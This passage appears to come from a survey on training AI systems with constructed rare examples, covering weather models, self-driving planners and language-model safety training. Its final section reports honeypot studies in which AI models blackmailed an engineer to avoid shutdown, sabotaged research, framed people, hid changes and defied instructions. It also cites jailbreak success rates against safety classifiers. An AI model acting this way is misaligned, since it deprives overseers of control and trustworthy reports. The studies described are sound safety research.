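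The network normally learns from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have higher categories, from 1 to 5, and lower pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 and above. These moments made up a quarter of the data. In a comparison version, they instead removed a random quarter that contained no strong cyclones. In two further versions, they removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic.

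They trained five networks on each version and tested them on the 20 strongest cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm, from slightly different starting conditions.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | About the same |
| No strong cyclones anywhere | Storms stop strengthening at around 980 hPa |
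| No strong cyclones in one ocean | In that ocean, worse than with complete data, but many storms fall well below 970 hPa |

Removing a random quarter of the training data did no harm, so the networks trained without strong cyclones failed because they lacked those cyclones, not because they had less data. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any they had trained on, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h within a day in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm. Yet they forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones as well as the other networks did, so the usual test scores would not have revealed the problem.

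The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, in the large winter storms of the middle latitudes. These storms did not help, probably because their wind can be weak where the pressure is lowest, whereas a tropical cyclone has violent wind near its low-pressure centre. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help, because the same physical process drives them. For 3 of the 13 strong storms in the Western Pacific, networks trained without any strong cyclones from that region did about as well as those trained on the complete data.

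Sun and colleagues also examined whether a physical rule could make up for the storms missing from the training data. In a real cyclone, the wind and pressure around the centre satisfy a known balance. All the networks violated this balance near the centre, including those that forecast strong storms fairly well, so the violation does not explain why the others failed. Penalising violations during training might make forecasts more realistic, but it would not necessarily make the storms strong enough, because a storm that is far too weak can still satisfy the balance perfectly.

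FourCastNet needed little enough computing power to be trained 25 times, though each run took about a week on four processors. Sun and colleagues expect other weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same way, but their study tested only this network and only cyclones.

### Simulated storms as training examples

Sun and colleagues doubt that image-style generators can supply the missing storms, since nobody has shown that they produce physically realistic extremes beyond their training data. They consider physics simulations more promising. A simulation uses equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture behave, and those equations also apply to storms nobody has recorded.

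Simulations are slow, however, and extreme storms are as rare in them as in reality. Rare-event sampling produces these storms sooner by running many simulations at once, stopping those that are unlikely to lead to one, and continuing from slightly altered copies of the promising ones. An AI weather model can estimate with little computation which simulations are promising, and the resulting storms then go into the model's training data. The conference abstract *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* describes such a system.

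According to a press release from the same research group, *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (GlobeNewswire, April 2026), as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve a model's forecasts of gray swans. This agrees with Mintun's finding that a few examples of the right kind are enough, but a press release is weak evidence for such a strong result.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a recorded hurricane and use a weather model to find small changes in the initial conditions that would have made it far more dangerous. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but their altered version turns west like Hurricane Sandy and has a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data. The network in *3DTCR* (2026) adds fine detail to cyclones in coarse forecasts. It was trained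 only on detailed physics simulations of Western Pacific storms, but it also strengthened the winds of a storm in the Eastern Pacific and one in the Atlantic. There were no equally detailed simulations of those two storms to check the results.

### Which similarities matter

In these experiments, learning carried over to new cases when the training data included cases that resembled them in the features the network used to answer. People cannot always judge this resemblance by eye. The two kinds of noise look alike, but training on one did not help with the other, whereas training on an overlay of shifted pictures did help with motion blur. Mid-latitude storms reach the same low pressures as strong cyclones but did not help as training examples, while cyclones from a different ocean did. An expert who constructs examples of a danger therefore needs to test whether training on them helps the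 network with the real danger.

Larger models and broader training data have weakened this pattern in some places. Mintun and colleagues also tested five image networks whose robustness came mainly from sources other than augmentation, such as a better design or more training images. Their errors on the new disturbances ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C, so they did not consistently do worse. Augmentation is still a dominant approach to making networks robust to distorted images, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

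Tests of newer weather models have confirmed that learning carries over between regions. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. To find out why, they fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data in which similar storms elsewhere never brought more than 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its general accuracy hardly changed. This test is less clean than the one with cyclones because the altered storms stayed in the data with false rainfall amounts, so GraphCast learned something untrue about them instead of learning nothing.

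GraphCast still underestimated severity. For the five heaviest comparable rainfalls from 2020 to 2023, it forecast only 30 to 60 mm when 90 to 100 mm fell, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. This is partly because such models smooth out small, intense features. If a model forecasts a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place, that counts as two errors, one where it forecast the rain and one where the rain fell, so a blurred forecast gets a lower loss.

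Recent AI forecasts of cyclones are also better at predicting location than strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three newer AI models on 178 cyclones. The best of them, FGN, predicted location better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics-based system predicted more accurately.

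Most AI weather models train on a reconstruction of past weather that understates the winds in cyclones. Better data can correct much of this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a database of cyclones and predicts their intensity better than a specialised physics-based model. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) applied a simple correction to the output of an existing AI model, which brought it up to the level of the best operational intensity forecasts. Both results concern strong cyclones in general, and neither study repeats the experiment of removing such storms from the training data.

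Geekweek's *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą. Zaskakujące wyniki badań* reports that physics-based forecasting still outperformed AI models on record-breaking weather in a 2026 comparison by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues. The AI models systematically underestimated temperatures in record heat waves, and their forecasts became less accurate as the extremes grew.

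## Generated dangers for self-driving cars, 2018 to 2026

Physics simulations can generate storms that nobody has recorded, but no comparable equations describe what drivers and pedestrians do. Engineers who want a near-collision as a training example have to construct one and work out what the car should have done. In 2018 researchers at Waymo did this by making simple changes to recorded drives. By 2026 developers could generate camera footage of almost any hazard they could describe, but they had published few measurements of whether using this footage makes cars safer.

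### Perturbed paths and penalties for collisions

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network that learned to drive by imitating about 26 million examples from about 60 days of human driving. Other software detects what is around the car and gives the network an overhead map instead of camera images. The map is 80 metres wide and shows the lanes, the traffic lights, the planned route and a box for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. From this map, the network predicts where the car should be at each of the next ten 0.2-second steps, and a controller turns the predicted path into steering and braking.

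The network trained by imitation alone got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it, although there was room to pass. The recordings contained no collisions, and small errors led the network into positions the recordings did not cover, as had happened with ALVINN.

Another problem was that the network's map showed the car's own recent path. Human drivers slow down before they stop at a stop sign, so a network can learn to stop only if the car is already slowing. When it drives by itself, it then never begins to slow. Bansal and colleagues removed the recent path from half of the training examples so that the network had to use the sign instead.

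Bansal and colleagues altered the recorded paths to show the network how to recover from errors. Their program kept the start and end of a short stretch of driving, moved the car's position in the middle by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve through the three points, and the second half of the curve showed how to get back to the lane. They discarded curves too tight to drive. A program can redraw a map from the new position, whereas ALVINN's software had to estimate what the camera would have seen at the edge of a shifted picture. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

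They deliberately kept altered paths that ran into another car or off the road, because they also added penalties for both. For each future step, the network outputs a map $B$ with the probability that the car will cover each pixel. The collision penalty is

$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_x\sum_y B(x,y)\,\text{Obj}(x,y),$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the map's width and height in pixels, and $\text{Obj}$ is 1 wherever there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives a 50% probability to each of 100 pixels that a parked car occupies, the sum is 50. The penalty for leaving the road has the same form, with 1 for every pixel that is not road.

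Like a hint, these penalties don't require a correct path, but they do require examples that trigger them. On the original recordings, the collision penalty soon falls almost to zero, because a network that has learned to predict human paths predicts no collisions. The altered paths continue to trigger the penalty throughout training.

The altered paths can also make the training objectives conflict. When a path hits a parked car, following it lowers the imitation part of the loss but raises the collision penalty. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried halving the imitation weight and, separately, setting it to zero for a random half of the examples, which they call imitation dropout.

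They trained five versions of the network and tested each in simulation on 20 variations of several situations. All five could follow a lane and stop at signs and red lights, but they performed differently in the harder situations.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane after a displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Collides about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never succeeds |
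| With altered paths | Collides about half the time | Succeeds in 50% |
| With altered paths and penalties | Collides about half the time | Succeeds in 50% |
| The same, imitation at half weight | Collides about half the time | Always succeeds |
| The same, with imitation dropout | Collides in 10% | Always succeeds |

The altered paths depict recovery and taught the network to recover, but they did not teach it to pass a parked car. Adding the penalties changed little until imitation dropout gave them more influence. The remaining 10% is two collisions in 20 runs, and in some runs the car approached so fast that perhaps no driver could have passed. Behind a very slow car, the network trained with imitation dropout twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. The version with half-weight imitation did better there. Bansal and colleagues list excessive aggression in new and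 rare situations among the network's faults. They also let it drive a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns as it had in simulation, but they give no counts.

An open-loop test compares the path a network predicts with the path a human drove. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, so its mistakes affect what it sees next. The network trained with imitation dropout drove far better in closed-loop tests, but in their open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, it predicted human paths less accurately than the network trained by imitation alone.

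### Ways to make a hazard for cameras

Many newer planners (the programs that choose a car's path) work directly from camera images, so a hazard constructed for them has to look right in every camera at once for several seconds.

One method edits a reconstruction of a real street. Software turns a recording into a three-dimensional model, often made of many soft-edged coloured blobs (3D Gaussian splatting), and engineers then move the vehicles and the viewpoint. The resulting images look much like real camera footage, except where an edit exposes something the recording barely showed, such as the far side of a parked van.

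Another method changes how road users move, for example by adjusting another vehicle's path until the tested car crashes. Gong, Zhang and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi argue in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) that such a search often produces unrealistic behaviour. They built a generative model that turns ordinary traffic scenes into dangerous ones by distribution matching, which means that the generated scenes should resemble dangerous traffic as a group and need not be the worst crashes a search can find.

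Engineers can also describe the hazard in words and have a generative simulator, or world model, produce the footage. This needs no recording of the hazard or the street, but it gives less control over each vehicle's exact position and timing.

Developers can use a generated hazard to test a planner or to train it. Testing requires only a way to recognise a failure, such as a collision, but for training someone must also supply the right response, or at least a score for the planner's own attempts. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generative simulator mainly for testing, with 300 interactive scenarios of eight unusual types, and suggests that developers can also train on its data.

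### Turning ordinary streets into near-collisions

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) of Delft University of Technology report the most detailed published results on training. They reconstructed each of 53 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, as an editable model. The recordings did not have to contain any danger.

Their program first picks a conflict point that the recorded car reaches 5 to 15 seconds later. It then looks for another vehicle in the scene to be the threat, and a starting place from which that vehicle could drive to the conflict point. It prefers vehicles that the original cameras saw from the angles the new scene will show. Hybrid A\*, a standard path-planning method, finds a route that a real car could steer, and the program times the threat so that both vehicles arrive together. If the recorded car needs 8 seconds and the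 threat drives at 25 km/h, the threat must start about 56 metres back along its route. If no moving threat is possible, the program can leave a stationary vehicle in the way. It excludes collisions from behind because they do not require evasive action.

The recorded path now ends in a crash, so it can no longer be the label, and the program computes a swerve or a braking response to replace it. For a swerve, Hybrid A\* plans a path that leaves the original one about 25 metres before the conflict point and rejoins it afterwards. For a braking response, the car stays on its path and stops with a safety margin, using a reaction threshold of 15 metres. The program always chooses a swerve when a moving vehicle approaches head-on, and it rejects the scene if there is no room for one. The expert knowledge therefore consists of a few geometric rules and distances, and no human driver demonstrates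 the manoeuvre.

The program then renders the camera pictures, and a separate image model repairs gaps and deformed vehicles. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a possible threat path. Theocharous and colleagues chose 259 of these for rendering and accepted 188 after automatic checks and visual inspection. An accepted scene took about 20 minutes of computing on average, most of it for reconstructing the street. Adding another hazard to a street that has already been reconstructed takes about three minutes.

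### Why two planners gained unequally

Theocharous and colleagues fine-tuned two existing planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 generated scenes mixed with 100 ordinary recorded ones. They kept 20 generated scenes from other streets for an open-loop test. For the closed-loop test, they ran each planner 2,000 times on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark in which vehicles on a collision course appear in reconstructed streets.

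| Planner | Average distance from the computed path after 3 s | Collisions in the closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 16.77 m | 66.7% |
| UniAD, after | 1.99 m | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, before | 1.97 m | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, after | 2.39 m | 28.2% |

UniAD learned to reproduce the computed paths but still crashed almost as often as before. It hit fewer stationary vehicles (23.1% instead of 33.1%) but slightly more vehicles coming from the front or side. SparseDrive moved further from the computed paths but had about half as many collisions, with fewer for all three kinds of threat. The open-loop distances would have wrongly suggested that UniAD had improved more, and open-loop results were similarly misleading in ChauffeurNet.

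Theocharous and colleagues hypothesize that the difference lies in how the planners represent a path. SparseDrive bases its plan on a fixed set of 18 typical paths, none of which came from emergencies. Before the fine-tuning, they extracted nine evasive paths from the generated scenes and added them to the set. UniAD has no such set and had to learn evasion entirely through changes to its parameters. Adding the nine paths without any training raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%. They do not report results for SparseDrive fine-tuned with only its original 18 paths, which would show whether the extra paths mattered.

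Part of the gap may come from how Theocharous and colleagues chose which version of each trained planner to test. SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after the second of five passes through the training data, so they kept the version from that pass. They mention no such choice for UniAD. If those closed-loop results came from the same benchmark, choosing a version this way also makes the 28.2% somewhat optimistic.

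After the training, SparseDrive scored worse on the standard nuScenes test of ordinary driving. Its average distance from the human path after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its open-loop collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. UniAD's results hardly changed. The larger distance need not mean worse driving, for the reason ChauffeurNet gives, but almost half of the training pictures came from hazardous scenes, and a planner trained on so many emergencies may well evade too readily. A closed-loop test on uneventful streets would have shown whether it does.

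### Waymo's and Mobileye's generators

Waymo presented a far more flexible generator in February 2026. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) explains that it adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind simulator trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained the model to produce matching lidar data, the distance measurements its cars use along with their cameras. Because the videos covered much more than driving, the model can show things Waymo's fleet has never recorded.

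Engineers control the model in three ways. They can change what the car does in a recorded drive and see what would have followed, rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. The example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

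Waymo seems to use the model for both training and testing. It writes that its software masters difficult scenarios in simulation before encountering them on the road, and that the simulations create a stricter safety benchmark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the model as a tool for training on unusual cases. Waymo gives no figures on how the cars drive with and without the model, and it doesn't explain where the correct response to an elephant comes from.

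Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its generated situations on its software's own failures. *Diagnosing the long tail* (Mobileye, 2026), published in late May, introduces Meteor, which searches millions of hours of recorded driving for situations that the software handles badly, and Genario, which generates more of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain the reasoning in *Driving The Long Tail*. In large networks, the loss falls roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.1}$ or more slowly, where $n$ is the number of examples. At a rate of $n^{-0.1}$, reducing the loss from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ would take about $10^{40}$ times as much data.

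They also object to the average loss as a target. Suppose the software always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, and such a scene makes up one in ten million examples. A loss of 50 on that example adds 0.000005 to the average, so training has almost no reason to correct it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to minimise

$$\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

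where $s$ is a type of scene that can be described in words and $G(s)$ produces many variations of it. The worst type of scene now determines the whole value, however rare it is. If the software fails on all variations of the fallen motorcyclist, the value is 50. Averaging within each type protects against bad data. A single mislabelled picture may also have a loss of 50, but if the software does well on similar scenes, the average for that type stays low.

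Meteor proposes a cause for a failure, for example that the software misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches the recordings for "torso visible, no legs" and similar descriptions. If the software does clearly worse than average on the scenes this search finds, those scenes go into training. If there are too few recorded scenes, a generator makes more and varies the light and weather. Mobileye has published examples of these scenes but no measured improvement.

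### Coverage, realism and artefacts

Mobileye's method can only start from a failure in its data, and the company says that Meteor does not pursue "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that they will almost never recur. Theocharous and colleagues compare their own system with World Engine, another 2026 system, which also begins with risky events in recorded drives. CriticalScenes does not need such events, but its hazards are all vehicles, so training on them gives a planner no examples of a child, a flood or a fallen load. Waymo's text prompts have the widest range, but somebody still has to think of a hazard before writing a prompt for it.

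The realism of a generated scene is hard to judge by eye. Zeng and Dong survey simulators that calculate the future in a compressed form, and they name drift and hallucination over long sequences as persistent problems. Such a simulator usually produces each moment from the ones before, so its errors accumulate. They also stress that better-looking images do not necessarily make closed-loop driving safer. For example, a lorry that gets slightly shorter over five seconds may look convincing to a viewer but still teach a planner to misjudge the gap.

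Developers disagree about whether to generate video or edit reconstructions of recorded drives. Theocharous and colleagues prefer to edit reconstructions because they consider generated video too imprecise for teaching a planner exact distances. Waymo argues that reconstructions break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, and that its own generative model stays consistent there. It uses a more efficient version of the model for long scenes, and considers simulations made from real footage the most realistic and factual. Waymo presents descriptions and sample videos, whereas Theocharous and colleagues measured one aspect of realism, whether planners could still detect the inserted vehicles. Within 35 metres, both planners detected more than 95% of the unobstructed ones. This shows that the vehicles were recognisable, but not that they moved as real drivers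 would.

Rendering artefacts raise the same problem as the smears in ALVINN's shifted pictures. In the CriticalScenes training data, every rendered scene contained a hazard and every ordinary scene was a real recording. A planner could therefore learn to evade whenever the picture looks rendered, the same kind of shortcut as when rule-based networks reach correct decisions with wrong concepts. Theocharous and colleagues argue that the planners did not overfit to their renderer, since NeuroNCAP uses different reconstruction software. They also kept the planners' visual parts fixed during fine-tuning, which limits what the planners could pick up. But NeuroNCAP's pictures are rendered too, and its scenarios are built around threats. A direct test would be to render some uneventful streets and check that the planner drives on.

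### The recalls of 2026

Public evidence on how self-driving cars handle rare hazards comes mostly from accident data and recalls. Waymo issued several recalls in 2026, all for hazards that anyone could have listed in advance.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The incident happened in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it kept its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Later that month it suspended all service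 in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026).

The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so this was not simply a failure to recognise an unfamiliar sight. More pictures of floods would correct the error only if they were paired with the right response, which on this road was to stop.

The recall over construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, avoiding one hazard led the car into another, which is a risk with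 any method that trains or programs a car to handle hazards one at a time.

Waymo had updated the software on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June, but the problem returned. In November California barred the cars from its freeways, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall over closed lanes, though it had no remedy ready. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. It also describes a second recall that day, filed after a collision, over police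 officers directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the affected fleet at 4,488 vehicles.

Waymo's engineers had already considered both construction zones and floods. In 2025 they searched their driving log for construction zones, and the company's page about its world model showed the flooded cul-de-sac two months before the incident in San Antonio. Thinking of a hazard and being able to generate it was evidently not enough to make the cars handle it.

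The filings do not mention training data or simulation, so they are not evidence that simulated training caused the failures. Waymo has not disclosed whether its cars trained on generated floods or closed lanes. If they did, there might have been more failures without the generated scenes. To find out, Waymo would have to compare versions of its software trained with and without those scenes, as Bansal and colleagues did in 2018 with altered paths.

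## Safety examples written from principles for language models, 2022 to 2026

Unlike Waymo, developers of language models have published comparisons between models trained with and without constructed examples. Their examples are also much easier to make, because a language model learns to continue text. A dangerous situation can therefore be a page of writing, and another language model can write thousands of such pages. Somebody still has to decide what the right response is. Since 2022, developers have derived many of these responses from written principles, which are rules in ordinary language about how a model should behave.

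### From a principle to an example

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a method called Constitutional AI in 2022. Its researchers had a model answer harmful requests, then asked it to criticise and rewrite each answer using a principle from a written list, the constitution. Each request and its rewritten answer became an example for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In a later stage, the model judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and these judgements replaced human judgements about harm.

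Suppose one principle is that the model should not help people spy on each other. A model might invent a user who is suspicious of a partner and wants to read their messages, and first answer with instructions. It then compares this answer with the principle and replaces the instructions with a refusal and a suggestion to raise the suspicion openly. Al Iqbal's program RASCAL also turned rules into labelled examples, but it chose at random any details a rule didn't specify. A language model fills in plausible details, so the method works for situations more complicated than a string of letters. But if the model applies a principle wrongly, thousands of examples may contain the same error.

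Anthropic's constitution is now a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have.

### Filters trained on invented requests

Developers can also use written rules to generate training examples for a classifier that monitors a chatbot and blocks harmful requests and answers. Under the rules Anthropic used in 2025, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, an international category that includes nerve agents. Language models then wrote examples based on these rules. A classifier needs examples of permitted chemistry as well as forbidden chemistry, or it could learn to block the whole subject. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks,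 which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs a fortieth of the computing power of the paper's baseline classifier. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Such testing is better evidence than a test on more invented examples, because attackers look for whatever those examples missed. But the result does not rule out attacks that work on some of the eight questions.

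The new system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. Redwood Research's injury classifier, which had a different task, rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. If one request in 100,000 were a real attack, the new system would still refuse about 50 requests for every attack.

### Training on near copies of a test

Preparing a model to act by itself, with tools such as an email account, is harder than training a classifier to recognise harmful text. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in staged situations of this kind. In one, the model reads emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A staged situation that offers a model a tempting way to misbehave is called a honeypot evaluation. Earlier Claude models used blackmail in up to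 96% of such scenarios, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic Says 'Evil AI' Narratives Influenced Claude's Blackmail Behavior in Early Tests* (2026).

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. They considered whether training had rewarded it by accident, whether it was a side effect of training for other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap. They came to favour the last explanation. Nearly all the safety examples for the Claude 4 models were conversations without tools. In a honeypot, the model may therefore have fallen back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about hostile AI.

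Two observations fit this explanation. In a test that tempted Claude to sabotage research, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Further reinforcement learning on safety tasks also improved behaviour, which would be surprising if training had been rewarding blackmail.

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed the right choice in a very similar situation.

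Next, the researchers improved the responses by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, for example to be open about uncertainty, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so only their effect on the responses remained. In one response, the AI considers falsifying performance data to avoid being replaced. It explains that this would be deceptive, objects that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and decides to raise the objection through proper channels. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on a set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

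In responses written without the extra instructions, the model also refused to misbehave but discussed the ethical reasons less. The number of examples does not explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they cut each set in the comparison to 8,000 examples. The researchers had switched off the model's separate private reasoning for these examples, so the reasons appeared in the visible response.

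### Advice to people with dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test makes the test less informative, so Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the near copies lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots but not in the audit.

Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, show the same problem. Anthropic trained both partly on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Tech Times reports Anthropic's statement that its models have not blackmailed anyone in tests since Haiku 4.5, but this is weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 itself improved more generally.

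The researchers then wrote a set of examples in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. In one, the person responsible for protecting a power grid from hackers asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude discusses the risks on both sides but leaves the choice of threshold to the people who run the grid. Nobody threatens the AI in these conversations, and it has no tools to misuse.

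Claude produced this set in six steps:

1. It divides the constitution into sections.
2. For a section, it invents a situation in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafts the user's message.
4. It revises the message, for example if the user gives far more background than a real person would.
5. It writes a response under extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. It rereads the conversation next to the relevant section and rewrites the response to fit the section better.

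Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size | Misbehaviour in three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, AI resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near copies, with better reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Near copies, with better reasons, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
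| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best overall in the broader audit, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot sets. This is the most useful finding about dangers missing from the training data, because what the model learned from conversations carried over to situations of a different form.

When the researchers left out step 4, misbehaviour rose to 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they left out step 6, it rose to 19%, hardly better than with no added examples. The unrevised responses came from a model with extra instructions. Training on honeypot responses made with such instructions had brought misbehaviour down to 3%, though with far more text. The advantage of the advice set may therefore come as much from the rewriting as from the change of situation. Rewriting the honeypot responses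 in the same way would help to separate the two effects.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

If the model falls back on expectations from internet text, developers can also try to change those expectations. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with synthetic documents, machine-written texts that resemble ordinary training text and are meant to teach a model facts or expectations. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote several documents of each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. The researchers asked for some documents that criticised the constitution, because real discussion of it would not all be positive.

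The researchers added stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes how the AI reaches its decisions. None of these stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers trained the models first on the documents and stories, then on a small general set of chat examples. The models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

This result is not comparable with the drop from 22% to 1%, because it covers only the blackmail test and models at an earlier stage of training. But training on documents clearly requires a lot of text. After training on one set of more than 300 million tokens, about a hundred times the size of the advice set, the blackmail rate was still 25%.

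The models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same content written as questions and answers. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned to do more than recite it. But they gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because later training can undo what a model learned earlier.

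The researchers also varied the conversations used for reinforcement learning. They left the users' harmful requests unchanged, but added descriptions of tools that the model could call and made the developer's standing instructions more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model still improved faster on the honeypots. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial, while the results section describes a "small but significant" improvement. The comparison does not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the new instructions.

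### How far the evidence goes

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and models related to it or to Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind Anthropic's current models. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the honeypots, so their pretraining data could not have described the tests. This makes it more likely that the advice and the documents changed how the models behave in such situations. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has applied these techniques to every released model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but they have no systematic evidence on how the effect changes with model size.

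Three staged situations are a small sample of what can go wrong. Even in those situations, a model that never misbehaved in 1,000 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers also used the honeypots to choose between many versions of their training data, so the tests influenced the training even where the examples did not resemble them. The broader audit partly guards against this, but Anthropic built that too, as well as writing the constitution, generating the examples with its own models and selling the product. An outside group would have to repeat the experiments on other models to show that the method works generally.

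The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raises similar doubts about company incentives and about what such constructed scenarios can prove. It describes another scenario in which Claude found that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude to stop raising the matter, but Claude continued and helped an employee blow the whistle. The lead researcher considers this a serious gap in control. One could also see it as acting on principle, so researchers must decide which principle comes first before they count misbehaviour in such a test.

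A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog adds more kinds of failure, including altering records, hiding a change to a program, and coaching a human to act on the AI's behalf.

### Actions on real websites

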